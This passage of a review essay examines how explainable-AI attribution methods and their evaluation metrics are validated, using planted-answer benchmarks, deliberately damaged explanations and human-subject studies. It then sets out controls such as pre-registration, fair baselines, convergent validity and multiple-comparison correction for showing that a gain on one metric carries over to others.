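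Methods can also agree on a wrong answer, so Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features that couldn't help with the prediction and measured how often one appeared among the top five features. On two datasets, consensus training didn't increase this rate for any of six attribution methods. On the housing data, where agreement had risen so much, the rate increased for five of the six. Most of the increases were small, but the rate for SHAP went from 8.7 to 20.4 per cent. They conclude that the training doesn't corrupt explanations, but the housing results support this less well than the results on the other two datasets.

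Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) found much less transfer between attribution methods in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*. They trained language models to write explanations that depend on the same words of the question as the answer does, as measured by either LIME or a version of Integrated Gradients. The improvement carried over to other sets of questions but not from one attribution method to the other. The results may differ because consensus training simplifies the model itself, which reduces disagreement among all the methods, whereas Admoni and colleagues rewarded explanations whose attributions matched the answer's under a single method.

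### What applies to feature attributions

The general patterns in FaithMATE probably apply to attributions, because the tuned mixtures show similar patterns. Gains carried over between infidelity and average sensitivity to different degrees depending on the direction and the network, so transfer in one direction is weak evidence of transfer in the other.

Attribution metrics can also conflict. Attributions score better on robustness metrics when they stay stable, but better on the randomisation check when they change. Shanklin and colleagues found conflicts even among faithfulness metrics.

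FaithMATE and consensus training both change the model, so several metrics may improve together because the model became more accurate, more linear or more sensitive to its input. Tuning the weights of a mixture doesn't change the model, so it can't improve the metrics in this way.

One merged language model scored worse on Paraphrasing than both of the models it came from, but that result doesn't apply here either. The average of two tuned mixtures of attributions can't be worse than both on a squared-error metric with a fixed target, because the guarantee for plain averaging also applies to this average.

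Finding out whether any attribution metric has a recovered share like Filler Token's 83 per cent will take a new experiment. For example, measuring what share of the possible gain on ROAD comes from tuning on infidelity requires also tuning a mixture on ROAD. The quadratic solver can't do this, but the mixture has few enough weights for an ordinary numerical search.

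## Do better scores match known answers and help people?

Infidelity and ROAD both depend on how the network reacts to missing parts of an image, so they could share an error even if tuning on infidelity recovered most of the possible gain on ROAD. Ruling this out requires evidence from outside the metrics. Researchers have looked for such evidence in artificial cases with known answers, in explanations they damaged on purpose, and in experiments with people.

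### Planting the answer

The simplest way to know the right attribution is to generate the data from a formula. One benchmark in *AGOP-IxG* (2026) is a table with 20 columns, of which five determine the label and 15 are noise. Each column's true attribution follows from the formula. A network trained on the table gets 92.1 per cent of the test labels right, so it has learned something close to the formula, but perhaps not the formula itself. If the network relies on a noise column, an attribution that shows this is faithful to the network but scores lower against the formula.

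*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) avoids this problem by taking the answer from the trained model. It builds on FunnyBirds, a 2023 dataset of computer-drawn birds with separate parts such as a beak, wings and a tail. The program that draws a bird can also draw it without wings, showing the background behind them. The resulting fall in the network's output is the true importance of the wings. The training pictures include birds with missing parts, so a wingless bird is not out of distribution.

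Their new tests use silhouettes of the birds, time series traced from the outlines, and a three-column table. For the table, they lower one value by a hundredth of its range and measure the change in output. The results below are for the five methods they tried on both the silhouettes and the table. Overlap is 1 if the attribution matches the true importance exactly. The middle column of the results shows how well the scores separate relevant pixels from randomly chosen ones, where 0.5 is chance.

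| Method | Silhouettes, overlap | Silhouettes, separation | Table, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | **0.980** |
| Integrated Gradients | **0.380** | 0.510 | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | **0.380** | 0.555 | 0.636 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | **0.932** | 0.560 |

Even when evaluators know the right answer, the ranking of methods can reverse depending on how they measure distance from it. On the silhouettes, LIME has the worst overlap but the best separation. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME and Kernel SHAP first divide the picture into segments, which lets them exclude the background, but then assign importance to the wrong parts of the bird.

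The gradient scored almost perfectly on the table, but this answer key was bound to favour it. The key was made by changing one value slightly and measuring the effect, which is almost the definition of a gradient. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT measured something different, because they compared the input with a reference input of zeros.

Koenen and Wright (2024) show in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* that a feature's correct attribution depends on the question being asked. They generate data from $Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4$ plus noise, where $X_2$ averages 2. When $X_2$ equals 2, its correct attribution is 1 if we ask how fast the output rises with it, 2 if we ask what it contributes compared with a value of zero, and 0 if we compare it with its average. They argue that gradients are therefore unsuitable as the known answers for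 testing methods that try to divide up the prediction.

The usual objection to planted answers is that artificial cases may not represent ordinary models. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues accept this and recommend their tests as a complement to evaluation in real applications. I think the more specific problem is that the bird test relies on two conditions that an ordinary photograph classifier doesn't meet: the birds' parts can be removed cleanly, and the network was trained on birds with parts missing. A method could find the wings in this test and still fail on ImageNet. Failing such a test is somewhat more informative than passing it, provided that the method and the planted answer address the same question.

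### Grading the metrics themselves

Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, test both attributions and metrics on images where the right answer is known. They put geometric shapes on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* series and train networks to name the shape. Every kind of shape appears on the same range of backgrounds, so the background gives no clue to the answer. The networks reach about 99 per cent accuracy, so they must be using the shape. For ten attribution methods on four networks, the researchers measure how closely each heatmap matches the shape and how well each metric's scores track that match.

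Average Drop, a widely used metric, tracked the match with known answers worst, both here and on FunnyBirds. It multiplies the image by the heatmap and measures how much the model's confidence falls, and a small fall counts as good. A heatmap that gives every pixel the top score leaves the image unchanged, so it gets a perfect result. On ImageNet photographs, a heatmap with the same middling score at all but two pixels did about as well on Average Drop as real methods, but it scored low on ROAD.

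ROAD also tracked the known answers better than Average Drop did. This makes it more worrying that tuning on infidelity barely improved ROAD scores in the experiments of Decker and colleagues.

ARCC, which Domeniconi and colleagues designed themselves, did best on the shapes. It combines ROAD with rewards for compact heatmaps and for heatmaps that stay similar when recomputed on the masked image. On FunnyBirds, ARCC and ROAD were about equal. ARCC's lead on the shapes may come partly from the dataset, since some of the shapes are very small and a reward for compactness suits them. The answer key also marks every pixel of a shape as equally important. A network might recognise a triangle from one corner, and a heatmap that correctly showed only that corner would match the key poorly.

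### Damaging an explanation on purpose

On real data nobody knows the best explanation, but it is easy to make an existing one worse. A good metric should then give it a worse score. Selbæk and Hammer used this idea in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* to test five established metrics and a new one of their own.

The metric measures how well an explanation can reproduce the model's predictions. It first turns the explanation into one curve per feature, which shows how the feature's contribution changes with its value. For a new input, it takes each feature's contribution from its curve, adds them up and compares the total with the model's prediction. The method fits only an overall level, so a good match has to come from the explanation.

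They damage an explanation by adding random noise to its curves, with a standard deviation of half, one or two times the curve's own. They also shuffle each curve, which keeps all its values but attaches them to the wrong feature values. A curve that correctly rose with age might then peak at 30 and dip at 60. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each metric scored the intact explanation as better, averaged over 13 real datasets. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

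| Metric | Shuffled | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1 | Noise 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 99.8% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 99.4% |
| New metric | 99.5% | 93.2% | 96.2% | 98.1% |
| Maximum sensitivity | 95.6% | 95.7% | 95.9% | 96.1% |
| Infidelity | 34.7% | 75.7% | 88.7% | 96.2% |
| Sparseness | 29.1% | 36.8% | 36.1% | 36.4% |
| Complexity | 28.3% | 34.1% | 33.3% | 33.8% |

Of the established metrics, faithfulness correlation and maximum sensitivity reliably rated the intact explanation as better. Infidelity handled heavy noise but usually rated the shuffled explanation as better than the intact one. Selbæk and Hammer consider shuffling the most important case. They explain that shuffling preserves the sizes of the attribution scores, and that infidelity largely tests size.

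At every level, the damaged explanation did better on complexity and sparseness (a measure of how unequal the features' scores are). Noise inflates some features' scores by chance, which makes the attribution look more concentrated. Neither metric is meant to measure faithfulness, but tuning on them could reward damage.

The infidelity result raises doubts about the mixtures that Decker and colleagues tuned to infidelity. Even with the mildest damage, infidelity scored the intact explanation better than the damaged one only about three times in four, and the difference between a tuned mixture and a plain average may well be subtler than that damage. The result doesn't show that the mixtures are bad, though, because the two studies used different perturbations. Selbæk and Hammer added a little random noise to the columns of a table, whereas Decker and colleagues blurred a fifth of a photograph.

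Maximum sensitivity probably did well because noise and shuffling make the curves jagged, so the attribution jumps between neighbouring inputs, and maximum sensitivity detects such jumps. If the researchers had flattened the curves instead, it would presumably have rated the damaged version better, as it does any constant attribution.

Selbæk and Hammer raise the related concern that their test is not independent of some of the metrics it evaluates, because they damage the curves and three of the six metrics use attributions derived from those curves. Damaging the attributions before turning them into curves might change how the metrics rank. But they argue that this connection can't justify a metric scoring a shuffled explanation above an intact one. They also don't claim that their own metric is the best, as it did slightly worse than faithfulness correlation, though the difference could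 be due to chance (p = 0.371).

### Faithful is not the same as useful

An attribution can pass all these tests without helping anyone. Selbæk and Hammer point out that an explanation that spread its information over forty features would score well on their metric but be useless in practice. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) warns that researchers often confuse faithfulness with usefulness, which here means a person's success at some task.

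People's approval of an explanation is a poor guide to whether it matches the known answer or helps them. Domeniconi and colleagues imagine a set of X-rays in which every image with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A model trained on them learns to detect the cross. A heatmap that highlights the cross is correct, but a doctor would probably call it a bad explanation. People can also make the opposite mistake of trusting a heatmap because it highlights what they would look at, which *AttributionLab* (2023) describes as confirmation bias.

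People also do not necessarily prefer what helps them. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which participants trusted one of two decision aids more and rated it as more helpful, but performed significantly better with the other.

### Do automatic scores predict how well people do?

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to decide whether a network had labelled an image correctly. Everyone saw the image, the label and the network's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training images with the same label. One type of heatmap came from a program that finds the most prominent object without using the classifier.

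| Shown in addition to the label and confidence | ImageNet, % correct | Dog breeds, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Prominent object, ignoring the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the three heatmaps did not differ significantly in usefulness, so the one that contained no information about the classifier was about as useful as the two that did. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best support the prediction, than with no explanation. These averages come from a deliberately difficult mix of images, including some altered to fool the network.

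Nguyen and colleagues then compared people's accuracy with three localisation scores, such as whether the brightest pixel lies inside a box that annotators drew around the object. The highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet. The correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on dogs and for Extremal Perturbation on both datasets.

This is evidence against using localisation to predict usefulness, but it does not apply to infidelity or deletion tests. The reported correlations may also understate the real ones. They cover only images that the network had labelled correctly, and accuracy on a single image can be very noisy because the study guaranteed only two viewers for each combination of image and explanation.

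The task matters too, because deciding whether a dog is a Gordon setter depends on knowing dogs as well as understanding the network. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) proposes a measure that focuses on understanding the network. Participants study images with the model's predictions and explanations, then predict the model's output. An explanation's usefulness is their accuracy divided by a baseline accuracy, so a value above 1 means the explanation helped.

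*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* compares automatic scores with people's ratings instead of their performance. An explanation in this study is a set of sentences meant to support a system's answer, and its automatic score measures its overlap with sentences that people had chosen. Schuff and colleagues took ten question-answering systems from a public leaderboard and added five artificial ones, such as a system with correct answers and random explanations. Five participants rated each system, for a total of 75 participants. Most correlations between automatic scores and ratings were below 0.5.

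Schuff and colleagues also found signs of Goodhart's law. The leaderboard ranks systems by one combined score for answers and explanations. They grouped the systems by submission date in 12-month windows. In the early windows, the combined score correlated moderately with people's ratings, but the correlation fell over time and became negative for some ratings. They conclude that a single target score becomes less informative the longer people compete on it.

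That conclusion fits the theory, but ten systems is a very small sample to divide by date. The correlation could also have fallen because later systems had more similar scores, which would leave less variation to correlate with the ratings. The decision-aid experiment also showed that ratings may not reflect how much an explanation helps.

### Simulated users

Experiments with people are too expensive to run for every metric and task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* suggests simulating the users with an algorithm first. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) do this for properties of attributions in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*. They optimise attributions for robustness, sparsity (few non-zero scores), both or neither, and make them as faithful as each choice allows. Their simulated user is a small decision tree that learns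 a task from ten examples and applies at most two tests before giving an answer.

The most useful property depended on the task. The most faithful attributions best helped the simulated user detect whether a model had used a forbidden feature, such as gender in a loan decision, because the others could hide a small dependence. Robust attributions best helped the user predict whether changing one feature would raise or lower the output, at least when the model combined a general trend with small local wiggles.

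The function $f(x) = x + 0.3\sin(10x)$ shows why. At $x = 0.314$, its gradient is about −2, which suggests that raising $x$ lowers the output. But raising $x$ by 1 increases the output by about 1.16. A robust attribution is not affected by the wiggles and gives a score near 1, which correctly predicts the increase. One could also say that the robust attribution is faithful to large changes and the gradient to tiny ones. An evaluator makes the same choice between large and tiny changes when picking the perturbation for infidelity.

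Faithful and sparse attributions worked equally well for predicting the model's output, but a simulated user who could consider only two features did better with sparse ones.

Nofshin and colleagues then gave the same tasks to people, using a story about treating aliens so that prior knowledge couldn't help. The simulation had predicted 17 differences. Among the 156 participants who passed the comprehension checks, seven of these were statistically significant, and none was significant in the opposite direction. All three predictions about the forbidden feature held. The median group size was only ten, so the study could have missed many real differences.

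Among the better-performing half of each group, 13 of the 17 results held. This support is weaker than it seems, because selecting people by their scores and then comparing those same scores reduces the variation within each group and makes the differences look more certain. Some participants had worked out how to use the explanation while others were close to guessing, so even the right property helped only some of them.

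If the pattern holds more widely, the same tuned attribution could help one person and mislead another. For example, tuning that makes an attribution more robust but somewhat less faithful might help a rejected loan applicant decide what to change, but keep the employee who checks the lender's compliance from seeing that the model relies slightly on gender.

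## What evidence would establish that a gain carries over?

No experiment so far has had all the controls needed to show that tuning a mixture of attributions on one metric improves it more generally. Decker and colleagues compared their mixtures with a plain average but reported no measure of uncertainty, and the paired tests of weighted Integrated Gradients covered only two metrics. Most of the necessary controls have been used, but in different papers, and each prevents a particular error.

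### Naming the metrics and their settings in advance

A metric's name doesn't fully specify how to compute it. In a deletion test, the evaluator must decide how many pixels to remove at each step, what to replace them with, and whether to rescale the attribution scores first. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, showed that these settings alone can determine which attribution method scores best.

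They took three step sizes, three replacements (two kinds of random noise, and blurring) and the option of rescaling, all common in published work. This makes 18 combinations. They then searched for the combination that most favoured each of three methods: the plain gradient, Kernel SHAP, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the features. These are the results on 500 chest X-rays, where lower is better:

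| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Gradient | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No method (the usual settings) | **21.31** | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| LRP | **43.53** | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Gradient | 25.86 | **19.61** | 19.99 |
| Kernel SHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | **19.55** |

Any of the three methods can rank first. On handwritten digits, replacing pixels with blur instead of uniform noise moved LRP from last place (25.19) to first (19.31).

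On ImageNet, the gradient stayed first in every setting that the search returned. But its average rank over all the settings was the worst of the three, so it must have ranked lower in some of them. The search could miss those settings because it maximised a difference in raw scores, which can be large even when the top rank doesn't change.

Wickstrøm and colleagues recommend averaging each method's rank over all plausible settings. This makes manipulation harder, but someone still has to decide which settings are plausible, and they warn that a badly chosen list could make the problem worse.

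Other metrics leave researchers similar freedom. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) tries 12 versions of faithfulness correlation by combining three fillings with four subset sizes. Dembinsky and colleagues counted more than 400 metrics in their review. Seth and Sankarapu (2025) point out in *Bridging the Gap in XAI* that researchers can also exploit this freedom unintentionally.

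The remedy is to write the plan down first. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, propose doing this once before training a model, to fix the question, data, metrics and baselines, and again before opening the test data. In one of their examples, a researcher predicting how far a social media post will spread can use the same data and model to report either nearly 100 per cent accuracy at predicting whether a post gets at least ten re-posts (few do) or an R² of about 35 per cent for the exact number.

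For a tuned mixture, the plan would list the tuned metric, the held-out metrics with all their settings, the candidate methods, the baselines and the smallest gain worth having. It should also set aside some test images, because researchers usually choose the candidates, the rescaling and the number of samples by looking at results on some images. Those choices can overfit to the images used, even though the solver tunes the weights separately for each image.

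### Convergent and discriminant validity

In psychology, Campbell and Fiske (1959) addressed how different a second measurement should be from the first. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, they argue that every test score reflects both the trait of interest and the method used to measure it, so they recommend measuring several traits, each by several methods, and comparing all the correlations. A test has *convergent validity* if it agrees with different methods of measuring the same trait, and *discriminant validity* if it doesn't agree too closely with measures of other traits.

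One study they re-examined had measured schoolchildren's courtesy and honesty by classmates' ratings and by a word-association test. Rated courtesy correlated at 0.74 with rated honesty, but at only 0.13 with courtesy on the association test. The ratings may mostly have reflected how much the classmates liked a child. (The association test was also unreliable, which limits any correlation with it.)

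For attributions, the trait is a property such as faithfulness, and the method is everything else about the metric, including which regions it alters and what it replaces them with. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation could improve together only because both were computed by blurring the same patches. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) found signs of such an effect in explanations that use general concepts instead of input features. Faithfulness measures correlated at about 0.5 with one another and at 0 to 0.3 with readability measures, as expected if the two groups measure different properties. But faithfulness measures that shared a perturbation agreed more closely than the others.

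Campbell and Fiske treat independence as a matter of degree. Agreement between nearly identical measurements shows only that the result is repeatable, while agreement between very different ones is evidence that both capture the trait. This is the reason to hold out metrics at increasing distances from the tuned one. For a mixture tuned to infidelity on blurred patches, they could be:

| What differs from the tuned metric | Example | Worry that the check addresses |
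|---|---|---|
| The filling | Infidelity with the image's mean colour | The mixture exploits the network's reaction to blur |
| The formula | Faithfulness correlation | Only the scale of the scores improved |
| The way of removing pixels | ROAD | The gain is limited to random regions |
| The property | Average sensitivity | The gain came at the cost of stability |
| Everything | Planted answers, or people's success at a task | All the removal tests share an error |

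It helps to compare metrics that differ in only one way. If faithfulness correlation improves and ROAD doesn't, the reason could be how ROAD fills in removed pixels or the fact that it removes them in ranked order. A deletion test that also removes pixels in ranked order, but fills them in with a blurred version of the image, would separate these explanations.

A real gain in faithfulness should appear on other faithfulness metrics, at least those that test a similar claim, but it need not appear on metrics of robustness, localisation or complexity. Similar gains on all these metrics would be a reason for caution, because they would suggest a general cause, such as less weight on one very poor candidate. That would still be an improvement, but tuning on almost any sensible metric might have produced it.

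The analogy with psychological tests has limits. Campbell and Fiske compare correlations across people, but transfer is about gains, so the evaluator needs a common scale, such as the recovered share. Convergence also can't settle which claim an explanation should make. Shanklin and colleagues accept convergence as a check on different ways of measuring the same claim, but argue that the choice between claims must depend on how the explanation will be used.

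### Fair baselines

Comparing a tuned mixture with a plain average separates the effect of tuning from the effect of averaging, but the plain average also takes less computation. Decker and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation and argue that it is worthwhile. A fair test would also include a baseline that gets as much computation as the tuned mixture.

An obvious baseline for robustness tuning is a smoothed plain average of the attributions. Estimating average sensitivity from 50 samples already requires computing all seven attributions on 50 noisy copies of the image. Averaging those 350 attributions, much as SmoothGrad averages gradients, would produce the baseline with about the same amount of computation and without using any metric. Smoothing tends to lower sensitivity, so some of the gain credited to tuning might be available without it. For infidelity tuning, the evaluator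 could use the same 50 samples to pick the single best method for each image. Comparing the tuned mixture with that method would show how much mixing adds.

Hofman and colleagues warn that researchers may put more effort into tuning their own method than into tuning the baselines. Even trivial baselines can be hard to beat. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested methods for tracing an AI agent's failure to its source. The methods clearly beat a position-only baseline in only eight of 30 combinations of method and benchmark, and in only six after correction for the number of tests.

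### Paired differences and many comparisons

The evaluator should compare the methods image by image and report an interval for the average difference. *Playing the network backward* estimates uncertainty with a bootstrap. It draws a new set of test images at random 10,000 times, allowing repeats, and calculates the mean scores for each draw. The interval is the middle 95 per cent of the results. Each draw uses the same images for every method, so the comparison stays paired.

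Testing six held-out metrics on five networks takes 30 comparisons. Even if tuning had no effect, one or two would be expected to fall below the usual threshold of p = 0.05 by chance. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), two of more than 30 tests fell below it, so the paper reports counts corrected for multiple comparisons instead.

Holm's correction is a simple option that compares the smallest of $k$ p-values with $0.05/k$, the next smallest with $0.05/(k-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) applied it to pairs of methods and found that the 0.013 difference between Grad-CAM and a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients was not significant.

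A non-significant result doesn't show that a gain failed to carry over, because with too few images the confidence interval may include both a large gain and a large loss. The plan should therefore state the smallest gain that would matter. If the whole interval lies below that value, any transfer was too small to matter. The experiment also needs several networks, because resampling images can't show whether a result holds for other networks.

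### Changing the tuned metric and the strength of tuning

Tuning on infidelity alone tests only whether gains carry over from infidelity to other metrics, not the reverse. The evaluator should tune on each metric in turn and hold out the others, as Sun and colleagues did with chains of thought. This provides the direct gains needed to calculate the recovered share. It also keeps researchers from reporting only the tuned metric whose gains happened to carry over.

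Evaluators should record each run's held-out scores at several points between the plain average and the tuned weights. In the pixel example with $b = 0.6$, moving halfway to the tuned weights lowered the second metric's error, but moving all the way raised it. An evaluator who looked only at the end points would miss the improvement at the halfway point and conclude that this tuning does harm.

The evaluator should record results for a free search over pixel scores as well as for mixtures, because a held-out score may fall only under stronger optimisation. If the evaluator uses a held-out score to decide where to stop, they must judge the result with another metric.

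### Explanations that should fail

The evaluator should also score some deliberately bad attributions, such as a constant, random scores, the output of an edge detector and the heatmap of a different image. If one of them beats the plain average on a metric, a gain on that metric is weak evidence of a better explanation. The set needs variety because a constant attribution exposes the weakness of robustness metrics, but it takes something like Selbæk and Hammer's shuffled explanations to expose the weakness of the infidelity metric.

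Another option is to include a bad attribution, such as an edge detector, among the candidates. If tuning on a metric gives the edge detector a large weight, that metric is a poor target.

The randomisation check should cover the mixture as a whole. After randomising the network's parameters, the evaluator recomputes every candidate and combines the results with the original mixture weights. If the tuned mixture changes much less than the plain average does, tuning has favoured methods that depend less on the model. Sarpong and Commey list the check as "necessary, not sufficient".

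### From results to claims

The results for a mixture tuned to infidelity on blurred patches might look like this. All the numbers are invented.

| Metric | Edge detector | Plain average | Tuned on infidelity | Tuned directly | Gain over plain average (95% interval) | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, blurred patches, new samples (lower is better) | 3.90 | 3.00 | 2.60 | 2.60 | 0.40 (0.34 to 0.46) | – |
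| Infidelity, mean colour (lower) | 4.00 | 3.20 | 2.90 | 2.80 | 0.30 (0.23 to 0.37) | 75% |
| Faithfulness correlation (higher) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.04 (0.03 to 0.05) | 80% |
| ROAD, fall in output (higher) | 6.0 | 8.5 | 8.6 | 10.5 | 0.1 (−0.1 to 0.3) | 5% |
| Average sensitivity (lower) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −0.02 (−0.03 to −0.01) | −20% |
| Overlap with planted shapes (higher) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.00 (−0.02 to 0.02) | 0% |

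This mixture is better at predicting what happens when someone alters random regions of the image, and the gain doesn't depend on blur. But it hardly improves the ranking of pixels that ROAD tests. The top of the ROAD interval, 0.3, is only 15 per cent of the possible gain of 2.0, so a lack of data doesn't explain the small gain. The mixture also does no better on the planted shapes and is slightly less stable, so calling it "more faithful" would go too far.

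Different results would justify different claims:

| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Gain on new samples of the tuned metric | Better on this metric, with these settings |
| Gain also with other fillings and formulas | Better at predicting the effect of altering random regions |
| Gain also on ROAD | More faithful according to several kinds of removal test |
| Gain also on known answers, on several networks, with the randomisation check passed | More faithful, for models and tasks like those tested |
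| People do better at a task | More useful for that task |

If the mixture had instead scored 9.7 on ROAD, a recovered share of 60 per cent, the claim about several kinds of removal test would be reasonable, unless the edge detector also scored 9.7. If a baseline with the same computation had matched the tuned mixture on every metric, the results would not support any claim about tuning.

Published claims are sometimes broader than this scale allows. Decker and colleagues write that lower maximum sensitivity shows their approach "improves attribution robustness in general". Maximum and average sensitivity both measure how much attributions change under small noise, so that result alone supports only the claim that the attributions change less under such noise.

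### Reporting checklists

Recent checklists cover part of what a reader needs to judge whether a gain carries over. Sarpong and Commey propose ten items for any attribution study, including the reference input, the random seeds, a randomisation check, and at least one metric each for faithfulness and stability. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) proposes a card for each explanation method, with a description and a set of scores.

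*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) proposes a card for each new metric, with fields for assumptions, known failures, disagreements with other metrics and "gaming risk", which is how a method could score well without improving the property the metric is meant to measure. For the deletion test, the sample card's example of gaming is highlighting pixels whose removal makes the image look unnatural. The same card mistakenly treats a high area under the deletion curve as good, when a low area is better. This mistake is easy to make because the template has no field for which direction is better.

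Neither the ten-item checklist nor the metric card has a place to record which metrics the researchers tuned on or how many metrics and settings they tried. For a tuned attribution, this information may be the most important to report.

### Objections

No finite set of metrics can prove that an explanation is good. Han and colleagues' theorem implies this for nonlinear networks, because any simple explanation does badly on some set of altered inputs. Sun and colleagues say that they measure agreement between proxies and don't claim to verify them. But the claims in the table are limited comparisons, which evidence can support without proving. A test adds more support when the claim could easily have failed it. Infidelity tuning could easily have left ROAD unchanged, but it was very unlikely to fail on a slightly different blur. Ten more metrics that use the same patches would therefore add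 little.

A held-out metric can also become weaker evidence if it is used to choose between methods. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good versions of a mixture and keeps the one with the best ROAD score. If the scores contain independent, normally distributed noise, the chosen version will on average look about 1.9 standard errors better than it is, even though nobody meant to tune on ROAD. The same bias can arise across a field if papers with good ROAD scores are easier to publish.

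Hofman and colleagues describe how machine-learning competitions limit this problem by keeping the test answers secret. A metric's formula can't stay secret for long, but an organiser could withhold the images, the fillings used for removed pixels, and the networks. A team working alone can save the check that differs most from the metric it improved until the end, and report how often it looked at each score.

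A single metric may be enough when an explanation has one fixed use. If that use determines what a correct explanation must predict, a gain on the metric that tests this prediction is the gain people want, and it doesn't need to carry over to other metrics. The evaluator would still need new samples, the plain average and paired comparisons.

It is hard to find a use that settles every choice. In the loan-notice case that Shanklin and colleagues studied, official guidance supports comparing a rejected applicant with applicants who only just passed, but it doesn't determine how to rank factors that matter only in combination. While a choice like that remains open, the evaluator should check that the gain holds under each reasonable option.
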